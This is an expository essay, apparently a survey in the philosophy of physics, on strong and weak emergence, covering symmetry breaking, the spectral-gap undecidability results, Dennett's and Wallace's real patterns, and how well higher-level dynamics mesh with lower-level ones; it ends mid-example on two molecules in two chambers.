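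In "The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism" (1992), Brian McLaughlin argued that results like Heitler and London's ended Broad's tradition, and that philosophical objections had little to do with it. He thought the doctrine was coherent but no longer supported by evidence. That seems right, although Heitler and London's calculation for one small molecule could not have settled the matter without the many calculations that followed.

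Broad was partly right, because the bond depends on the joint state of the two electrons, which nobody could discover by studying each atom alone. He did not foresee that one general law would cover the joint states of every combination of charged particles. He separately claimed that a "mathematical archangel" who could deduce the structure of ammonia would still not know what it smells like, and calculating binding energies does not test that claim.

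### Too many numbers

The methods that work for hydrogen quickly become impossible to use for larger systems. Suppose 300 particles each have two possible states, such as spin up and spin down. Together they have 2³⁰⁰ possible arrangements. A wave function assigns a number to each arrangement, so writing it down takes about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. In "The Theory of Everything" (2000), the physicists Robert Laughlin and David Pines wrote that nobody can accurately solve the equation for ordinary matter for more than about ten particles, and that no future computer will change this.

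This argument is about the size of the calculation. The list is finite, so the calculation could still be done with unlimited paper, and the micro state still fixes the answer. The argument also exaggerates the size, because matter at low temperatures is rarely in an arbitrary state. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, note that physicists can efficiently approximate the ground state (the lowest-energy state) of a chain of particles with products of matrices when a fixed amount of energy separates it from the next state up. Two 100 by 100 matrices for each of the 300 particles come to six million numbers, which a laptop can store.

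Chemists mostly avoid the wave function. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that the electron density of a ground state, which depends on only three coordinates, determines its energy. Chemists use approximate formulas to calculate the energy from the density, and they fitted some of these formulas to measurements, so the results are not deduced from the Schrödinger equation alone.

Laughlin and Pines had a better argument, that an approximate calculation could never establish an exact result. In the quantum Hall effect, the conductance of a thin layer of electrons in a strong magnetic field takes values that are whole-number multiples of e²/h, where e is the electron's charge and h is Planck's constant. Experimenters have confirmed this to parts per billion, even in samples full of impurities. Laughlin and Pines attributed this exactness to "higher organizing principles" that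 hold regardless of the microscopic details.

But a theorist can prove that details make no difference without calculating each one's effect. Matthew Hastings and Spyridon Michalakis did this for the Hall effect in a 2015 paper. They started from a microscopic model of interacting electrons, assumed an energy gap above its ground state, and proved that deviations from the whole-number values shrink almost exponentially as the sample grows. The organising principle is real, and it follows from the microscopic model if the gap is assumed.

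### Broken symmetry

Philip Anderson's "More Is Different" (1972) starts from molecules. Ammonia is a pyramid, with a nitrogen atom on one side of a triangle of hydrogen atoms. The Hamiltonian is the same whichever side the nitrogen is on, so the states of definite energy are the symmetric combinations

(|left⟩ ± |right⟩)/√2

and in neither of them is the nitrogen on a particular side. If it starts on the left, it tunnels through to the right and back about 24 billion times a second. Anderson noted that the heavier molecule phosphine should do this about ten times more slowly, and that a sugar molecule from a living thing never seems to turn into its mirror image at all. The laws are still symmetric, but the sugar is not, and an observer who saw only sugar might not guess the symmetry.

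Large systems show the same thing more clearly. In Rizi's example, a fridge magnet loses its magnetism above roughly 450 °C and regains it on cooling. The same Hamiltonian describes the magnet in both states and favours no direction, yet the cooled magnet is magnetised in a particular direction.

The magnet's earlier state and small outside disturbances determine the direction, and these are micro facts too. The example therefore shows that the laws alone do not fix the macro state, which anyone who allows for initial conditions should accept. Diamond and graphite, which McKenzie cites as different wholes made of identical carbon atoms, are a similar case, since the history of a lump of carbon determines which of them it is.

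Anderson did not claim otherwise. He doubted that we could start from the basic laws and rebuild the world, and the history of superconductivity, in which a cold metal loses all electrical resistance, supports him. Experimenters discovered it in 1911, but theorists did not explain it until 1957, about thirty years after the relevant quantum laws became available. That delay is good evidence about how scientists make discoveries, but not evidence that superconductivity fails to follow from those laws.

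### Whether a molecule has a shape

Some philosophers of chemistry think that strong emergence begins with molecules. Ethanol and dimethyl ether each consist of two carbon nuclei, six hydrogen nuclei, one oxygen nucleus and 26 electrons. Their atoms connect in different orders, and ethanol boils at 78 °C while dimethyl ether boils at −24 °C. But the Hamiltonian of an isolated molecule includes only the particles' masses, charges and motions, so the two substances have the same Hamiltonian. This Hamiltonian also treats all directions alike, and a ground state that shares this symmetry has no bond pointing in a particular direction.

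Chemists calculate the shapes of molecules with a method that Max Born and Robert Oppenheimer introduced in 1927. Even the lightest nucleus is 1,836 times heavier than an electron and moves much more slowly. So chemists hold the nuclei still in one arrangement, solve the Schrödinger equation for the electrons, and repeat this for other arrangements. The resulting energies form a landscape in which the nuclei move. Ethanol and dimethyl ether are different valleys in the same landscape.

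Guy Woolley objected in "Must a Molecule Have a Shape?" (1978) that this procedure assumes the shape at the start, when the chemist chooses where to hold the nuclei. Robin Hendry used this objection to argue for emergence. He argued that an approximation ought to resemble the exact solution, but here the exact solution has a symmetry that the approximation lacks. He thought this left open the possibility that the physics of the particles does not determine molecular structure, and perhaps that the structure constrains how the particles move.

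Alexander Franklin and Vanessa Seifert replied in "The Problem of Molecular Structure Just Is the Measurement Problem" that a molecule in a superposition of two structures raises the same difficulty as any other superposition that we never observe, and that whatever resolves the general difficulty will resolve this one. Decoherence explains much of why we don't observe such superpositions. For example, Johannes Trost and Klaus Hornberger calculated in 2009 how collisions with gas molecules stop a small molecule, D₂S₂, from tunnelling between its left-handed and right-handed forms.

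Hendry also moves too quickly from the Hamiltonian to the micro state, because the Hamiltonian doesn't determine which state the molecule is in. A molecule in a bottle of ethanol is in a state concentrated in the ethanol valley, where it will stay for a very long time, rather than in the symmetric ground state of its 35 particles. Two molecules can have the same Hamiltonian and be in different states, just as two planets can obey the same law of gravitation and follow different orbits.

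Woolley's remaining complaint is that chemists assume such arrangements instead of deriving them. They no longer have to for the smallest systems. The most precise calculations for hydrogen treat both nuclei and both electrons as moving. In 2011 Edit Mátyus and colleagues did the same for three charged particles, two of them identical, and varied the masses. When the identical pair is light, as in a hydrogen atom with an extra electron, the pair is most likely to be near the centre. When it is heavy, as in two protons sharing an electron, its density forms a hollow shell, as it would for a rotating dumbbell, even though the calculation didn't assume that structure. Doing this for ethanol would be enormously harder, so for most molecules the case for deriving structure from quantum mechanics rests on extrapolation. It also needs some solution to the measurement problem.

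### Leggett on Ohm's law

Anthony Leggett, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on superfluids, complained in 1992 that most supposed derivations in solid-state physics are "bogus". His example was Ohm's law, by which the current through a wire is proportional to the voltage. He said that physicists derive it only with assumptions they would not have thought of unless they already knew the answer, and that some of those assumptions presuppose the result. Ellis and Drossel, who defend strong emergence, endorse his discussion in *How Downwards Causation Occurs in Digital Computers* (2019).

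The textbook derivation shows what he meant. An electric field E pushes on an electron of charge −e and mass m, and collisions slow it down at a rate set by a time τ:

m dv/dt = −eE − mv/τ

When the velocity v settles down, it equals −eEτ/m. With n electrons per unit volume, the current density is then

J = (ne²τ/m)E

So the current is proportional to the field, as long as τ does not depend on the field. Assuming that is very close to assuming Ohm's law. A τ of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds gives the right conductivity for copper, but textbooks usually calculate that figure from the measured conductivity.

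There is an independent reason for the condition, however. In a copper wire carrying one ampere per square millimetre, the electrons drift at less than a tenth of a millimetre per second, while the ones that carry the current move at about 1.6 million metres per second. The field changes their motion so little that it can hardly affect how often they collide. Physicists can also calculate τ from the vibrations of the metal's atoms, but they still have to assume that successive collisions are statistically independent. This is an assumption about typical initial states, much like the one that decoherence requires.

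Leggett went further and said that deriving bulk behaviour from microscopic laws was impossible in principle. In 1993 Nikolai Chernov and colleagues proved Ohm's law for weak fields in a model where a single classical particle bounces among fixed obstacles while an artificial thermostat keeps its energy constant. The model is far simpler than a real metal such as copper, but the proof shows that there is no general barrier to deriving a law of resistance from reversible laws of motion.

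Theorists have also predicted properties of solids before experimenters measured them. In 2017 they calculated that a compound of lanthanum and hydrogen, LaH₁₀, would superconduct near room temperature at about two million atmospheres. Within two years experimenters had made it and found superconductivity at about 250 K. The calculation relied on a theory that physicists had developed by studying known superconductors, so Leggett was right that knowledge of the higher level guides the search, but needing that guidance does not by itself make a derivation circular.

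### Universality

Near certain phase transitions, very different substances behave alike. As a liquid and its vapour approach the temperature T_c at which they become indistinguishable, the difference between their densities shrinks in proportion to (T_c − T)^β, where T is the temperature and β is about 0.33. The magnetisation of some magnets falls to zero with the same exponent. Water molecules and magnetic atoms have little in common, so one might suspect that the explanation lies above the level of atoms and molecules.

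Physicists explain the agreement with the renormalisation group, which Kenneth Wilson developed in the early 1970s. In one model, a magnet is a grid of spins, each up or down. Rizi illustrates the method's basic step by grouping the spins in blocks of four and replacing each block with a single spin that follows the majority. The physicist works out how the new spins interact, then repeats the step on them. Most details of the original interactions shrink each time. In this class of systems, the detail that shrinks most slowly falls to about 0.57 of its size each time the length scale doubles, and so to about 0.00001 of its original size after twenty doublings. A few quantities grow, such as the distance from the critical temperature. Substances that differ only in the details that shrink have the same exponents.

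Robert Batterman has argued, notably in *The Devil in the Details* (2002), that this explanation does not reduce to the physics of the parts. A sharp phase transition requires a sudden break in some quantity, and the equations of statistical mechanics produce such breaks only for infinitely many particles. Since a real kettle contains finitely many molecules, Batterman thinks a true description of them cannot yield an explanation that depends on infinitely many.

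Jeremy Butterfield answered in "Less Is Different" (2011) that this behaviour already appears, to a good approximation, in large finite systems. In a cube of 10²³ particles, for example, the transition should be blurred over only about a trillionth of the critical temperature. One of the sharpest measurements of a phase transition ever made, on liquid helium aboard the Space Shuttle in 1992, resolved differences of about a billionth of that temperature. The blur is therefore too small to detect, and the infinite limit is a convenient way of ignoring it.

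Franklin defended a similar view in "Universality Reduced" (2019), but he wanted to keep the higher-level explanation. Separate molecular derivations for water and for a magnet would give the same exponent without explaining why they agree. The renormalisation group explains the agreement by showing which differences between the two systems don't affect the exponent. Batterman is right that this is a distinct kind of explanation. But the calculation starts from the interactions between the parts, so the exponent is a poor example of something those interactions don't determine.

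### A question that no algorithm can settle

Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) showed in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* that whether a material is gapped or gapless is in general uncomputable, unlike the properties in the cases so far. The spectral gap is the difference in energy between a system's ground state and its next state up. A material is gapped if, as the sample grows without limit, there is one ground state and the difference stays above some fixed amount. It is gapless if the energies above the ground state merge into a continuum. The distinction determines much of a material's behaviour at low temperatures.

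Cubitt and colleagues proved that no algorithm can take a description of the forces between neighbouring particles and always determine which kind of material results. They did so by building a computer into a square grid of particles, roughly as follows:

- For each whole number n, they specified interactions that are the same all over the grid, with the digits of n encoded in one of the numbers that define them.
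- These interactions give the system a ground state that contains a superposition of every successive step of a computation, in which a universal computer reads n and then runs a program on it.
- An extra energy cost applies if the computer ever halts. For a single computer this cost fades away as the grid grows, so they added a pattern of tiles that never repeats and contains squares of ever larger sizes, each with its own copy of the computer. The costs then add up.
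- They coupled all this to a second, gapless system, in such a way that the material has a gap of at least 1 if the program halts and no gap if it runs for ever.

An algorithm that could always detect the gap would therefore determine whether any program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. It also follows that, for any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list, there are materials of this kind that cannot be proved from those axioms either to have a gap or to lack one.

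The theorem is about infinite grids. The gap of a finite sample can be calculated from a finite, though very large, matrix. But the result still matters for finite samples, because some of these materials look gapless at every size up to a threshold, where a gap of 1 suddenly appears. No algorithm can calculate this threshold in general. A physicist who has measured or simulated samples up to a certain size therefore has no general method for predicting how a larger one will behave.

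Whether the gap is strongly emergent depends on what "follows from" means. The interactions determine whether each grid is gapped, but no finite procedure always reveals the answer. Similarly, the rules of the Game of Life determine whether a starting pattern will eventually die out, but no algorithm can decide this for every pattern, because players have built working computers in the game. Yet nobody thinks that a new force acts on the cells. These cases show that a system's rules can determine facts that cannot all be derived from them, so "derivable in principle" is too strict a test if it requires a finite derivation of every fact about an infinite system.

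It is less clear how much of this applies to actual materials. Cubitt and colleagues call their models highly artificial. Researchers later extended the result to one-dimensional chains, but Castilla-Castellano and Lucia showed that the construction for chains is extremely fragile. It uses markers to divide the chain into segments, and each segment lowers the energy by an amount that shrinks as the segment gets longer. For a segment of ten particles, this amount is already below 10⁻³⁰⁸ in the model's units. Adding an arbitrarily small energy penalty to each marker outweighs the reduction for long segments, so a computer only has to check chains up to a certain finite length, and the question becomes decidable. This result covers only that family of chains and doesn't settle whether the two-dimensional models are equally fragile.

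The undecidability might also have come from the edges of the sample. Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below*, using a gap defined for the infinite system that does not depend on any boundary. They gave a method for computing upper limits on this gap, as tight as anyone likes given enough computation, and proved that no general method can do the same for lower limits. Similarly, running a computer program can eventually confirm that it halts, but not that it will run forever.

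Xu and colleagues applied the method to a model magnet whose spins sit on a kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles and hexagons named after a Japanese basket weave. Simulations in 2011 suggested that this magnet has a gap, but others in 2017 suggested that it has none. Xu and colleagues proved that any gap is at most 0.94 times the strength of the coupling between neighbouring spins, which doesn't settle whether there is one. The undecidability theorems are about whole families of systems, and they give no reason to think that this magnet is one of the intractable cases.

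### The Yang–Mills mass gap

The most famous question about a gap concerns Yang–Mills theory, which describes the strong nuclear force that holds protons and neutrons together in atomic nuclei. Gluons, the particles that carry this force, have no mass of their own. But physicists expect that in a world containing only gluons, every excitation of empty space would need at least some fixed minimum energy, called the mass gap, so even the lightest particle would have mass. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof that the quantum theory is mathematically well defined and has a mass gap.

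In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in November that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. They devised stronger tests, which the proof passed, though they said it did not properly credit earlier work. A computer can check each step of a derivation, but people still have to check that its conclusion is about the thing they wanted to explain. The same issue arises with Nagel's bridge laws.

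The mass gap was still unproved at the end of November 2026. The physics blog 4gravitons (2026), in *Yang-Mills Exists*, calls existence "just the first step" of the prize problem. The numerical evidence for a gap is strong. Simulations on a grid of points in space and time put the lightest particle of the pure theory at nearly twice the mass of a proton. Those simulations extrapolate from finite grids, and that method cannot be reliable for every conceivable system. But Cubitt and colleagues say that their methods cannot show that any of the well-known open problems, including the mass gap, is undecidable.

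## When a higher-level pattern counts as real

Even if physicists could derive everything water does from the behaviour of its atoms, they could still disagree about whether the world contains water as well as atoms. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, discusses this using the example of a sealed box of fluid a few centimetres across.

For simplicity, he pretends that atoms are the most basic things. The atomic theory describes the box by the position and velocity of each of its atoms, of which there are about 10²⁴, so it takes 6 × 10²⁴ numbers. These change according to Newton's laws and the forces between neighbouring atoms. Fluid dynamics describes the same box with a few smooth functions, such as the density and temperature at each point, which change according to the Navier–Stokes equations.

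The philosopher W. V. Quine held that we should believe in the things our best theories refer to. For a box of fluid, the atomic theory refers to atoms and not to a fluid, but there is plainly a fluid in the box, and the evidence for fluid dynamics is excellent.

### Three answers that Wallace rejects

Some philosophers reply that the two theories are disconnected, and that each is a good guide to what exists in its own domain. Wallace thinks this is plausible only where reductions are incomplete, as they are in psychology. Physicists have derived the Navier–Stokes equations from the motion of atoms, most completely for thin gases, and have calculated how viscous such gases are. In 1860, James Clerk Maxwell worked out from the motion of molecules that a gas's viscosity should not depend on its density. The result surprised him, but his own experiments later confirmed it. It would be very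 odd if two theories so closely connected mathematically described unconnected things.

Others say that the fluid is just the sum of its atoms. This fits Nagel's model of reduction, because the bridge laws can then be identities, such as "the mass of fluid in a region is the total mass of the atoms there". Wallace objects that physicists don't use such sums when they derive fluid dynamics. In the clearest derivations he knows, the fluid corresponds to the broadest variations in how the particles are distributed. He adds that the atoms are isolated points in empty space, whereas the fluid of the theory is continuous.

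A defender could answer that real water is only approximately continuous. That answer seems good enough for water, but it works less well for other things physicists describe. A wave crossing a lake is not the sum of any particular water molecules, since it leaves them behind. Physicists also treat the vibrations of a crystal as a gas of particles called phonons, and no collection of atoms adds up to a phonon.

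A third group says the fluid is a convenient fiction and only atoms "arranged fluid-wise" exist. But atoms are not basic either, since they consist of electrons and nuclei. Physicists describe these with quantum field theories, and even the best of those theories approximates something more basic that nobody has yet discovered. Anyone who believes only in basic things must therefore treat every person and every object in every confirmed theory as a fiction. This position may be consistent, but it classes both water and phlogiston as fictions, so its supporters would need another term to distinguish them.

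### Bar codes and gliders

Wallace takes his answer from *Real Patterns*, a paper about beliefs by the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991). Dennett thought that beliefs were patterns, whereas many philosophers thought that they must either be particular things in the brain or not exist. He therefore needed an account of when a pattern is real.

Dennett printed six frames of 900 dots each, in ten rows of ninety. A program had filled every row with alternating runs of ten black dots and ten white ones, making five black bars, and had then changed some of the dots at random. In one frame the bars are almost perfect, while in another the program changed so many dots that nobody can see any bars.

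You can send a frame to somebody else as a bit map, which lists the colour of every dot and takes 900 bits. If only a few dots are wrong, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. With an efficient code, the list takes about 70 bits if one dot in a hundred is wrong, and about 730 if one in four is. If half the dots are wrong, the list takes all 900 bits, so describing the bars saves nothing.

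According to Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, even if no one ever finds that description. Someone who saw the same dots written as a string of letters and digits would probably notice no pattern, but the short description would still exist. Giving each frame a short name, such as "F", doesn't count, because the code has to work for every possible frame, and with so many frames the names would be about as long as the bit maps.

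People's interests affect which patterns they use. Dennett imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on what the next dot will be. Jones uses a simple pattern that is often wrong. Brown has found some order in what Jones dismisses as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes, but his calculations take longer. Jones can place more bets in the same time, and both may get rich. Scientists also accept some error for easier calculations when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's.

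Dennett's other main example comes from the Game of Life, the grid of cells that Bedau used to define weak emergence. A glider is a pattern of five living cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. No cell moves, and the glider soon occupies entirely different cells from the ones it started in. To find where it will be after 400 steps, one can apply the rule to every cell 400 times, or divide 400 by four and count 100 cells along the diagonal. The second method is much quicker, but it fails if other living cells get in the glider's way.

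Dennett imagines a chess-playing computer made of gliders and other patterns on a grid of roughly ten trillion cells. Someone who knew it was playing chess could guess its next move by looking for a good one, instead of calculating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. He thinks we do much the same when we predict that a man will duck if someone throws a brick at him.

On this view, the man's beliefs and desires are patterns in how he is disposed to behave. Jerry Fodor thought they would be real only if matching structures existed in the brain. Dennett did not rule out such structures, but he argued that many small processes could together produce an orderly pattern without any of them containing a copy of it.

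### Two cats in one wave function

Wallace turned this account into a general principle, which he calls Dennett's criterion. Under this principle, a macro-object is a pattern, and whether the pattern exists "as a real thing" depends on the usefulness of the theories that include it. By usefulness he mainly means how well they explain and how reliably they predict. Fluids and phonons both qualify. Wallace thinks physicists already follow this principle, since they readily accept new higher-level objects if the theory of them is useful and they can derive it from lower-level physics.

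He originally used the criterion to defend Everett's theory, in which a measurement has every possible outcome, each in its own branch. Mulder (2024), in *The Classical Stance*, examines this argument with a gentler version of Schrödinger's cat. A device measures an electron's spin and releases an anaesthetic if the result is "down". The Schrödinger equation then leads to a superposition of a universe with an awake cat and a universe with a sleeping one. If both have the same weight, the state is

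|A⟩ = (|awake⟩ + |asleep⟩)/√2

Wallace counts two cats here. But the number of terms in a superposition depends on how one writes it. A physicist could equally well write every such state as a combination of |A⟩ and

|B⟩ = (|awake⟩ − |asleep⟩)/√2

and the same state would then have only one term, |A⟩. Everettians therefore need a reason to count cats in the first way.

Decoherence is part of the reason, because it suppresses interference between the awake cat and the sleeping one. Each cat then behaves very nearly as classical physics predicts, so the ordinary theory of cats is useful in both branches and, by Dennett's criterion, both cats are real. Mulder objects that decoherence makes the two branches physically special without making the patterns in them more real than any others. The claim that they are more real depends on Dennett's criterion, which Mulder thinks Wallace has not defended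 in enough detail.

He is right that it is an extra premise, but the alternative way of writing the state does not remove either cat. Any short description of |A⟩ would have to mention one cat that is awake and another that is asleep. A sceptic might add that people in one branch can't use zoology to predict what the cat in the other will do. It would be circular to reply that people in the other branch can, because the argument is meant to establish that those people exist. Dennett's original test avoids this difficulty because it requires only that a short description exists.

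### Whether reality has levels

In *Reductionism*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argues that reality has only one level, and that the many levels we speak of belong to our descriptions of it, or in his terms, to the map and not the territory. A computer model of the airflow around a Boeing 747 may have no element that represents a quark. A model made only of elementary fields and forces would take impossibly long to run, but it would predict the flight more accurately. It would not need any element that represents a wing, because the facts about the wings would be implicit in it.

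Yudkowsky once met a man who said he had been a naval gunner and insisted that relativity gives the wrong answer for artillery shells, because Newton's laws govern anything that slow. He replied that relativity is always more accurate but takes longer to calculate. For a shell moving at 800 metres a second, the difference is a few parts in a trillion. Wallace would agree that nature does not switch to different laws for slow objects.

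Yudkowsky also rejects the view that wings and fluids are fictions. In *Reductive Reference*, he points out that an aircraft would drop out of the sky if its wings didn't exist. The wings exist implicitly in the aircraft's physics, and "Implicit existence is not the same as nonexistence."

Yudkowsky and Wallace both believe that wings exist and that the basic laws hold everywhere, including in fluids, so it is hard to find an experiment about which they would disagree. They differ mostly in emphasis. Yudkowsky compares levels to the scale of a map, which is a fact about the map. But whether a coarse map is useful depends on the territory. Engineers can describe the air around a wing with a few smooth functions because of how air behaves, and no choice of description would let them do the same for a frame of random dots. Yudkowsky doesn't deny this, but it is easy to overlook if one thinks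 of levels only as a convenience.

There may be a factual disagreement about whether reality has a most basic level. Yudkowsky writes that, as far as anyone can tell, only the most basic level exists. Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, thinks philosophers should not assume there is such a level. Current physics relies on both the Standard Model and general relativity, and neither is complete. If every level rested on a lower one without end, the claim that only the lowest is real would imply that nothing is real. Nobody knows whether the world is like that, but Wallace's account would work either way.

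### Useful to whom

A being that could keep track of 10²⁴ atoms would not need fluid dynamics. If patterns are real because they are useful, one might conclude that fluids do not exist for such a being. Mulder raises a similar worry when he compares Wallace's criterion with Bas van Fraassen's theory of explanation, in which whether an explanation is good depends on the interests of the person asking.

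Dennett accepts some relativity of this kind. Suppose Jones and Brown each attribute beliefs to Ella and use them to predict what she will do. Both are usually right, and although they sometimes disagree, neither is right more often than the other. Dennett thinks there might then be no further fact about which of them has described her real beliefs.

But a shortcut exists whether or not anyone needs it. The being that tracked every atom would still have missed something if it never noticed that a far simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. The length of a description does depend on the language, but mathematicians proved in the 1960s that the shortest descriptions in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a fixed amount, however much data there is. That amount could matter when describing 900 dots, but it is negligible for 10²⁴ atoms.

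James Ladyman and Don Ross removed human users from the definition in their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*. They require a real pattern to support predictions about unobserved cases and to have a more economical encoding than the bit map. They also require that no physically possible device could make the same predictions from a simpler real pattern. They measure economy by "logical depth", roughly the amount of computing needed to recover the data from a short description.

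They accept that what exists depends on scale. Ladyman notes that the best vacuum made in a laboratory contains more atoms per unit of volume than some of the gas astronomers study. Whether a region contains a gas therefore depends on how large the region is. An astronomer's purposes determine which scale she studies, but not which theories work at that scale. Classical mechanics is useless for electrons in atoms, even if a physicist would prefer to use it.

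Wallace himself raises a different objection, that calling a pattern "real" adds nothing to calling it "useful". A scientist who calls fluids real and one who calls them a handy way of talking about atoms will do the same calculations and get the same results. "Real" also cannot simply mean "existing" here, because anyone who sorts patterns into real and mere ones is already talking about both.

Dennett compared an object's centre of gravity with the centre of the smallest sphere enclosing all the socks he had ever lost. Both points are well defined, but only the centre of gravity is useful for prediction. He wanted to show that beliefs are as real as electrons or centres of gravity, and he declined to say whether that made him a realist. Even if the word "real" is not informative, comparing beliefs with electrons is, because it conflicts with the common view that electrons exist in a fuller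 sense than beliefs do.

### Whether any pattern is unreal

All of these accounts need some patterns to fail the test. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that none do. He starts from the fact that one can write any set of data E as a pattern A plus a remainder:

E = A + R

Scientists often find several patterns in the same data. The sea surface is about twenty kilometres further from the Earth's centre at the equator than at the poles, because the Earth rotates. Relative to a smooth ellipsoid, it is also about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because the Earth's mass is unevenly distributed. The sea is about 20 centimetres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end, and oceanographers attribute such regional differences to currents, winds and water density. A researcher studying one of these patterns treats the others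 as noise.

But the equation holds for any A, as long as R makes up the difference. McAllister argues that neither of the usual tests can separate the real patterns from the rest. The first test is whether a pattern continues in new data, but every pattern does so with some amount of noise, and he thinks any limit on the noise would be arbitrary. The second is whether a pattern shortens the description of the data, but if an experimenter changed the other causes, a pattern with a genuine cause might shorten it less than a bogus one. He concludes that all patterns are real, because the world causes the whole of the data and so something in the world must cause every component of it.

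That conclusion doesn't follow from the arithmetic. If a bathroom scale reads 70 kilograms, that equals 1,000 minus 930, but nothing weighing 1,000 kilograms pressed on the scale. Similarly, one could write the height of the sea as a portrait of Napoleon plus a remainder. The remainder would contain the same portrait with its sign reversed, and nothing in the ocean would have caused either portrait.

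The limit on noise need not be arbitrary either. For the bar code, the limit is one half, because at that point mentioning the bars no longer saves any bits. The experimenter who rearranges the causes until the bogus pattern fits the data best has given that pattern a cause, so it is no longer bogus in those data.

McAllister is right, though, that a weak signal may have a cause even if it fails to shorten the description of noisy data. Compressing the data is therefore better evidence for a pattern than failing to compress it is against one. McAllister is also right that noise in one study is often a signal in another. Astronomers ignored the lines that atmospheric ozone left in their records of starlight until Elizabeth Griffin used those lines to find out how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century.

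In *Emerging into the rainforest*, Franklin and Robertson (2024) offer a test that relies less on compression. They count a higher-level thing as real if it takes part in regularities that differ in kind from those of its parts and make most of the lower-level detail irrelevant, at least approximately. For instance, once we know the temperature of the water in a kettle, also knowing the positions of particular molecules barely helps us predict whether it will boil.

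The tobacco mosaic virus, a strand of RNA inside a tube of 2,130 identical protein units, passes the test. It discolours tobacco leaves, which the units cannot do separately, and knowing that an active virus is present is enough to predict the damage. A "trout-turkey", which consists of one trout and one turkey, fails because treating the two animals as one thing saves no work. Predicting where it will go still requires finding out where each animal is going. The centre of Dennett's lost socks fails for the same reason.

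A pair of stars orbiting a black hole meets the first condition, because an astronomer can often calculate the pair's path from its centre of mass alone. But the pair follows the same law of gravitation as each star, so Franklin and Robertson do not count it as something further. They call whatever passes their test "emergent", in a sense compatible with reduction. The test gives sensible results without referring to anyone's interests. However, it assumes that the higher-level sciences describe genuine laws and causes, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts that.

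### Mathematics first, objects second

Wallace thinks these disputes persist because philosophers treat a physical theory as a list of statements about objects and their properties. In his view, physicists represent the world primarily with mathematics, and descriptions in terms of objects are secondary.

Wallace's example is the density of a fluid. One could say that density is basic and that a region's mass is the density added up throughout it, or that mass is basic and density is the limit of mass divided by volume as the volume shrinks. These are different claims about what is fundamental, but the equations of fluid dynamics are the same either way, and no experiment could favour one over the other. He thinks there is no hidden fact about which is right. Similarly, electromagnetic theory does not settle whether a field is a thing spread through space or a set of properties of points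 in space.

Wallace applies this to the box of fluid. Under suitable conditions, some of the quantities in the atomic theory change very nearly as the Navier–Stokes equations require. This is a mathematical fact and doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. How best to put it into words is partly a practical matter, and it is best to talk about a fluid at large scales and atoms at small ones. Wallace thinks that once we know how the two theories are related, there is no further question about how the fluid itself is related to the atoms.

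Mulder replies that a match between equations doesn't guarantee that two theories describe the same kind of thing. Electrical circuits support his point, since the charge in some of them obeys the same equation as a weight bouncing on a spring, yet nobody thinks those circuits contain springs. Wallace's position is defensible only if the match extends much further than one equation. It does for the fluid, since the quantities derived from the atoms also account for how the fluid pushes on the walls of the box, carries heat and slows down a spoon.

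Wallace returns to beliefs at the end, though he warns that he is applying his account far outside physics. If a theory that attributes beliefs and desires to people is fairly reliable and is best stated in terms of beliefs, then people have beliefs, whether or not anyone can match each belief to a particular part of the brain. The woman's colleagues could predict that she would leave the meeting in time for her train, which is good evidence that the pattern is there, but nobody has a derivation for beliefs like the one for fluids.

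## What makes a higher-level description self-contained

Wallace's case for the fluid in the box relies on a mathematical fact: some quantities in the atomic theory change very nearly as the equations of fluid dynamics require. The same test applies to any two descriptions of one system. Suppose that a micro law φ turns each micro state x into the state one second later, and that a coarse-graining π turns each micro state into a macro state. There are then two ways to predict the fluid a second from now. One can follow every atom for a second and then average, or average first and then apply a macro law ψ. The macro description is self-contained if both methods always give the same answer:

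π(φ(x)) = ψ(π(x)) for every micro state x

Mathematicians say the two operations commute, and Jeremy Butterfield, in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014), says the micro and macro dynamics "mesh". The condition fails if two micro states share a macro state now but lead to different macro states a second later, because no macro law could then be right about both.

Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, add that the coarse-graining must not change with time. Otherwise, one could keep redefining the macro states to make the molecules in a cup of tea fit any law.

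### Two molecules in two chambers

When the micro law is random, the two methods must give the same probabilities. The mathematicians John Kemeny and J. Laurie Snell proved a test for this, which *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (Atay, Banisch and colleagues, 2016) restates. Once the micro states are sorted into groups, the groups obey a law of their own, whatever state the system starts in, if all the states within each group have the same total probability of moving into any given group.

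For example, a container with a left and a right chamber might hold two molecules. At each step, one molecule is picked at random and changes chamber with probability 0.2. The container has four micro states, such as LR, in which the first molecule is on the left and the second is on the right.

| From | to LL | to LR | to RL | to RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| LR | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
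| RL | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| RR | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

One macro description records only whether the molecules are together (LL or RR) or apart (LR or RL). Another records only whether the left chamber is full (LL) or not (the other three states). Adding up the entries in each row gives the probability of moving into each group:

| From | to together | to apart | to full | to not full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
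| LL | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| LR | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| RL | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| RR | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

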